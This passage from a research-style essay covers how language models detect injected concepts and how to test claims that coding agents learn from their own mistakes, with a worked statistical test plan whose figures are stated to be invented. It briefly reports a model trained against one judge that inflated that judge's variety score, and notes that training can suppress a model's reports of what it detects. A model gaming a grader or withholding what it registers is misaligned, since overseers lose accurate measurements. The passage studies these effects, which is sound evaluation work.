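*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. It identified two groups of features, which are patterns of activity that a separately trained tool extracts from the model. "Gate" features promote the answer "no" by default. "Evidence carriers" respond to injections in many directions and suppress the gates, which lets the model report a detection.

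Interventions supported this account. Resetting the most important gates to the values they have without an injection lowered detection from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Copying the gates' values from runs with an injection into runs without one produced false detections in up to 25.1 percent of trials. The features that most strongly promoted "yes" had no such effect, which is further evidence against a general bias towards yes.

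Naming the concept relies on largely separate, later mechanisms. This fits *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), which argues that models can detect an anomaly without identifying it and often guess a common word such as "apple". Experiments should therefore score detection and naming separately.

The ability to tell injected trials from untouched ones appears to come from later training. Before that training, Gemma reported injections about as often in untouched trials (42.3 percent) as in injected ones. Training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. Adding one trained vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms. A low detection rate may therefore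 reflect a tendency not to report injections rather than a lack of information.

The circuit does not settle whether the model monitors itself. Singh and colleagues note that it could be a detector of unusual activations that works like any other part of the model's processing. Macar and colleagues caution that injection is artificial and that the mechanism may not extend to states that arise naturally.

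*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) provides some evidence that it does extend. Components that detect anomalies also helped the model report signals it had produced itself, though the overlap was moderate. The paper leaves open whether models have privileged access without special training.

Training can make detection far more reliable, but it may do so by creating a new mechanism. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Rivera and Africa trained a model that detected 95.5 percent of injections without false alarms. Such results show that a model can learn to detect injections, but they don't show whether it could do so before training.

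### How much introspection requires

An injection experiment satisfies privileged access by design, because someone who sees only the text can't tell which trials were injected. Singh and colleagues consider privileged access necessary for introspection but not sufficient. Every answer a model gives depends on its activations. When a model judges whether a film review is positive, it uses internal representations of the review's tone, but nobody calls this introspection.

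They require a second-order process, which takes another of the system's processes as its input and can fail separately from it. For example, a person can answer correctly and still be wrongly unsure. The requirement resembles Nelson and Narens's meta-level. Singh and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot show that such a process exists, so even if a model passed their test with three answers, showing that it has one would also require evidence from its internal mechanisms.

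Other definitions of introspection require much less. Comsa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), propose a "lightweight" conception that requires a self-report to be accurate and causally connected to the state it describes. François Kammerer and Keith Frankish define introspection as representing one's current mental states in a way that can guide behaviour. With these definitions, researchers can test systems very different from humans without first settling how human introspection works.

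In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova raises three objections to the lightweight view. One is that introspection needs a subject that persists over time, and a model does not become one by rereading its chat history at each step. This objection matters for claims about self-knowledge in the human sense, but less for functional claims about a single answer. Zakharova also acknowledges that some people would allow a momentary subject to introspect.

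Another objection is that people cannot mistake whose hunger they feel, while a model that infers its temperature setting from a text could be judging another model's text. This objection is strong against the temperature experiments but weaker against injection experiments, where the text contains no sign of the injection. Even there, Gemma's confusion of injected and visible concepts shows that models can mistake a concept's source.

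Zakharova also objects that the lightweight view counts too much as introspection. A smart heating system monitors its rooms, adjusts itself and sends reports to its owner's phone, but it does not introspect. Kammerer and Frankish could reply that room temperatures are not mental states. Zakharova answers that their definition still gives no reason to treat the monitoring process as different from introspection. Requiring privileged access would exclude the temperature guesses, and also the heating system if a visitor with a few thermometers could monitor the rooms just as well.

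## A complete test plan with a worked example

Suppose a paper reports that a coding agent solves 50 percent of 400 tasks at its first attempt, and 68 percent after it reviews a log of its strategies and retries the tasks it failed. The paper concludes that the agent learns from its own mistakes. This example is invented, but a real test would need the same calculations.

The log lists each approach the agent tried on a task and why the agent thought it failed. Hidden unit tests determine which tasks get a retry, and the retry prompt also includes an instruction to try a different approach. The agent writes small tools as it works and keeps them for the retry, so comparing its own log with another run's is informative.

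### The arms

Every arm starts from the same 200 failed attempts and allows one retry. The table lists the controls in order of increasing setup effort, followed by the method in the paper.

| Arm | Invented score | Explanation it removes if the agent's own log scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Blind resampling | 62% | A second attempt |
| "Use a different approach" | 66% | More varied attempts |
| Shuffled log | 66% | A list of approaches to avoid |
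| Yoked log | 66.5% | Information that any similar failed run would supply |
| Own log | 68% | |

The shuffled log keeps the agent's list of approaches but replaces the reasons they failed with reasons from other tasks. The yoked log comes from another run that failed the same task with the same approach. This control takes the most compute because finding such a run requires at least one extra attempt per task. All three log arms include the request for a different approach. If they generate more tokens than blind resampling, another blind arm should get enough retries to match their token count.

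Two further arms check the experiment itself. *evalci* (2026) warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. The first arm therefore repeats blind resampling, and the experimenter should confirm that the two scores agree within the expected error. The second arm adds a working approach to the log. If the score still doesn't rise, the agent is probably ignoring its log, and the ordinary log's failure to help would reveal little about monitoring.

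### Dividing the 18 points

In the invented results, blind resampling accounts for 12 of the 18 points, and asking for a different approach adds 4. The list of failed approaches adds nothing, and another run's reasons add 0.5. Using the agent's own reasons instead adds the last 1.5 points, so only a twelfth of the gain depends on the log being the agent's own.

The division of the 6-point gain over blind resampling depends on whether the log or the request for a different approach is added first. Suppose one more arm shows the agent its own log without the request and scores 67.5 percent. If the log is added first, it accounts for 5.5 points and the request for 0.5. If the request is added first, it accounts for 4 points and the log for 2. Both steer the agent away from its first approach, so 3.5 points could be credited to either.

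Averaging the two orders would credit the log with 3.75 points and the request with 2.25, but that is only a convention. Putting the request first suits a test of metacognition because it shows how much the log adds to what a one-sentence instruction achieves. A paper should publish the score of every arm so that readers can divide the credit in other ways.

### How many tasks the test needs

Because every arm attempts the same tasks, only the tasks on which two arms disagree affect the difference between their scores. These are called discordant tasks. Suppose the own-log arm and the request arm disagree on 40 of the 400 tasks, or 10 percent. The own log alone succeeds on 24 of them and the request alone on 16, which gives the difference of 8 tasks, or 2 points. Its standard error is

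√(40 − 8²/400) / 400 = 0.0158, or about 1.6 points.

The 95 percent interval runs from −1.1 to 5.1 points, so the log could be slightly harmful or quite useful.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of paired tasks needed to detect a difference δ:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ².

The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of that size, at 80 percent. The variance of the paired difference, σ², is almost equal to the discordant share when the difference is small. Here N is 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.02², or 1,960 tasks. With 400 tasks, the chance of detecting a real 2-point difference would be only about one in four, and 80 percent power would require a difference of about 4.4 points. Detecting the 1.5-point lead over the yoked log would take about 3,480 tasks if the discordant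 share were the same.

Sample-size calculators for unpaired data can give the wrong answer when adapted to paired data. Kotawala shows that one shortcut halves the required sample size, giving 515 instead of 1,028 in a comparison of 65 with 60 percent.

The experimenter has to estimate the discordant share before the main run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the variance of the paired difference between two models is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is their accuracy. At 67 percent accuracy this is 0.22, which would require about 4,330 tasks. But these arms share their first attempts, as Verma's did, so they can differ only on the half of the tasks where the first attempt failed. If the rule also holds for retries, which succeed about a third of the time here, the variance is 0.22 on that half and 0.11 overall. Sharing the first attempts therefore halves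 the number of tasks needed, and 10 percent is only a slightly optimistic estimate of the discordant share.

Running several retries per failure also helps by averaging out some of the randomness in the model's answers. Wang found that this randomness usually contributes more to the variance than the choice of questions. If it contributed 0.08 of the 0.10, averaging four retries would reduce the variance to 0.02 + 0.08/4 = 0.04 and the number of tasks needed to 784. The total number of retries would rise, so this is mainly useful when suitable tasks are scarce. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, since that changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more between questions.

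The test needs more tasks if some of them are related. The same arm may do better on all the tasks from one software project, so 20 of them provide less information than 20 unrelated tasks. The usual correction multiplies N by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tasks per project and r is the correlation between their paired differences. With 20 tasks per project and a correlation of 0.05, the required number of tasks rises from 1,960 to about 3,820. For one real pair of models, Kotawala found that this correction raised the requirement from 432 questions to 13,621.

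### Testing several comparisons

McNemar's exact test suits this design. It treats each discordant task as a fair coin toss and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For a split of 24 to 16, the p-value is 0.27.

The paper's claim involves comparing the own log with each of four controls. If each comparison has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one can approach 20 percent. Holm's correction limits that chance to 5 percent. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold.

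Suppose the model solves 44 tasks only with its own log and 20 only with blind resampling. The p-value is about 0.004, which is below the first threshold of 0.0125. The next smallest p-value is 0.27, which is above the second threshold of 0.0167, so the procedure stops. With 400 tasks, the experiment establishes only that the own log beats blind resampling. Detecting a 2-point difference with 80 percent power at the strictest threshold would require about 2,790 tasks.

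A nonsignificant result does not show that the log is useless. To support that conclusion, the experimenter should decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. If the limit is 2 points in either direction, the usual test requires the whole 90 percent confidence interval to fall between −2 and 2 points. With 400 tasks, the interval extends 2.6 points on each side of the estimate, so no result could pass. With 1,960 tasks, it extends 1.2 points, so an observed difference of less than 0.8 points in either direction would pass.

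### What to record

Besides the scores, the experimenter should record the following for every arm:

- **Similarity between attempts**, including the share of retries that are nearly identical to the failed attempt.
- **The kind of strategy** in each attempt.
- **Tokens** read and generated, including those spent writing the log.
- **How often a retry happens**, and how often the agent finishes without changing anything.
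- **Answer changes in both directions**, from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

In the main experiment, the unit tests should trigger exactly 200 retries in each arm, so any other number indicates a fault. If the agent decided when to retry, the retry rate could fall to zero, as it did for Mirzaei's smallest model.

The main experiment retries only failures, so it cannot show right answers becoming wrong. A separate run should ask the agent to review all 400 tasks without seeing the test results. If it repaired 30 programs and broke 22, its net gain would be 2 points instead of 18. Blindly resampling all 400 tasks would provide a baseline for both numbers.

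Saving the raw outputs lets researchers find scoring errors. Verma discovered that one version of the scoring code stripped the indentation from programs, which can break a correct Python program. Verma also found that the system had produced scored records for a model that was unavailable.

### Classify strategies without knowing the outcome

Text similarity alone cannot identify a change of strategy. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people whether pairs of correct mathematics solutions used the same approach. Two common measures of text distance sometimes gave larger distances to pairs that shared an approach than to pairs that didn't, and light rewording was enough to cause this. An agent asked for a different approach could therefore repeat its old method in new words and still lower the similarity.

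Lee and colleagues count two approaches as different if they differ meaningfully in mathematical tools, problem setup, or viewpoint. Annotators applying this definition agreed on 80 percent of pairs. A GPT-5.2 judge matched the final human labels on 85 percent of pairs, and it disagreed with the annotators on 2 of the 64 pairs where they had agreed with each other.

Other definitions of strategy could invalidate a test of selective switching. The judge prompt in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also treats solutions as different when they share a general approach but differ in a crucial step, so correcting a slip could count as changing strategy.

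For programs, Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, provide a more suitable set of labels, with 13 programming paradigms, 64 techniques and 22 data structures. They also estimate how many distinct algorithms a set of programs contains, using a measure called the Vendi score. It is 1 when all n programs are identical and n when they have nothing in common:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the programs, scaled to sum to one. For two programs with a similarity of 0.6, the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2, and the score is about 1.65.

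In Jangra and Muresan's tests, repeatedly asking one model for a solution unlike its earlier ones produced a Vendi score of 8.83, compared with 6.69 for ordinary solutions pooled from 24 models. A one-sentence request could therefore plausibly diversify solutions as well as a log does. But models don't always follow a more specific instruction. Asking for an approach the model did not normally use raised that approach's share only from 15.4 to 34.7 percent, so the experimenter has to check what each retry did.

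The classification could proceed as follows:

1. **Develop the categories on pilot runs, then freeze them.** *AgentRx* (2026) used this procedure for types of failure, first letting categories emerge from the records and then applying fixed definitions to the rest.
2. **Remove the outcome from each record.** This includes test results, error messages, the name of the arm, the log, and remarks such as "my last approach failed". *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) codes agents' actions with 13 symbols, but has separate symbols for passed and failed tests. A blind classifier should see only that the agent ran a test.
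3. **Mix pairs from all arms.** The judge decides whether two attempts use the same strategy, without knowing which came first.
4. **Have people label a sample.** In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a model drafted labels for failed runs and two people finalised them independently, with high agreement (0.78 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect). Seeing the same draft may have brought their labels closer together, so at least some people should work without one.

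The judge should also be independent of any judge used to develop the agent. When Lee and colleagues trained a model to score well on one judge's measure of variety, that judge's count of distinct approaches fell by 18 percent, but an independent judge's count fell by 38 percent.

### Test whether the switching is selective

The last part of the experiment runs the selectivity test on 800 planted failures, half with a wrong approach and half with a slip in the right approach. If the two switch rates differed by more than they do under blind resampling, that would be evidence of monitoring. The rates in this table are also invented.

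| Arm | After a wrong approach | After a slip | Difference | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind resampling | 65% | 32% | 33 points | 0.85 |
| "Use a different approach" | 92% | 89% | 3 points | 0.18 |
| Own log | 88% | 61% | 27 points | 0.90 |

Seeing its own log makes the agent more selective than the bare request does, but not clearly more selective than blind resampling does. The difference in the own-log arm is 6 points smaller than in the blind-resampling arm, with a 95 percent interval from about −15 to +3 if the samples are independent. d′, which corrects for the agent's greater readiness to switch when it has a log, is almost equal in the two arms.

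Together, the scores and the switch rates distinguish four main outcomes.

| Supported explanation | Request against blind resampling | Own log against every control | Selectivity against blind resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | No better | Better | Higher |
| Diversification | Better | No better than the request | No higher |
| Both | Better | Better | Higher |
| Neither | No better | No better than blind resampling | No higher |

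If the agent scores best with its own log but doesn't switch selectively, the log may be supplying useful facts about the task. If it switches selectively but its score doesn't rise, it may recognise a bad approach without being able to carry out a better one. Lee and colleagues found that training a model to seek several approaches helped mainly on problems where the model could already make the alternatives work.

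The invented results are closest to diversification. The request scores 4 points above blind resampling, though that lead needs its own paired test. Neither the scores nor the switch rates show that the log adds monitoring. The paper can claim that its agent beats blind resampling, but not that the agent learns from its own mistakes. The agent may still do so, since the interval includes an advantage of up to 5 points for the log over the request.

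### A checklist for readers

Kamoi and colleagues published checklists for self-correction research, including one for negative results, which asks researchers to use strong correction prompts before concluding that a model cannot correct itself. A reader judging a claim of metacognition can ask:

- Does the method beat blind resampling that generates as many tokens?
- Does it beat a plain request for a different approach?
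- Who or what decided that the first attempt was wrong, and did that information reach the model?
- Does the gain shrink when the feedback or log is shuffled, or comes from another run?
- Are right answers that became wrong counted as well as wrong answers that became right?
- How often did the model reflect or retry?
- Did the people or models that classified strategies know the outcome?
- Is the difference large enough to detect with that number of tasks, using a paired test and a correction for several comparisons?
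- Did the researchers choose the main comparison before seeing the results?
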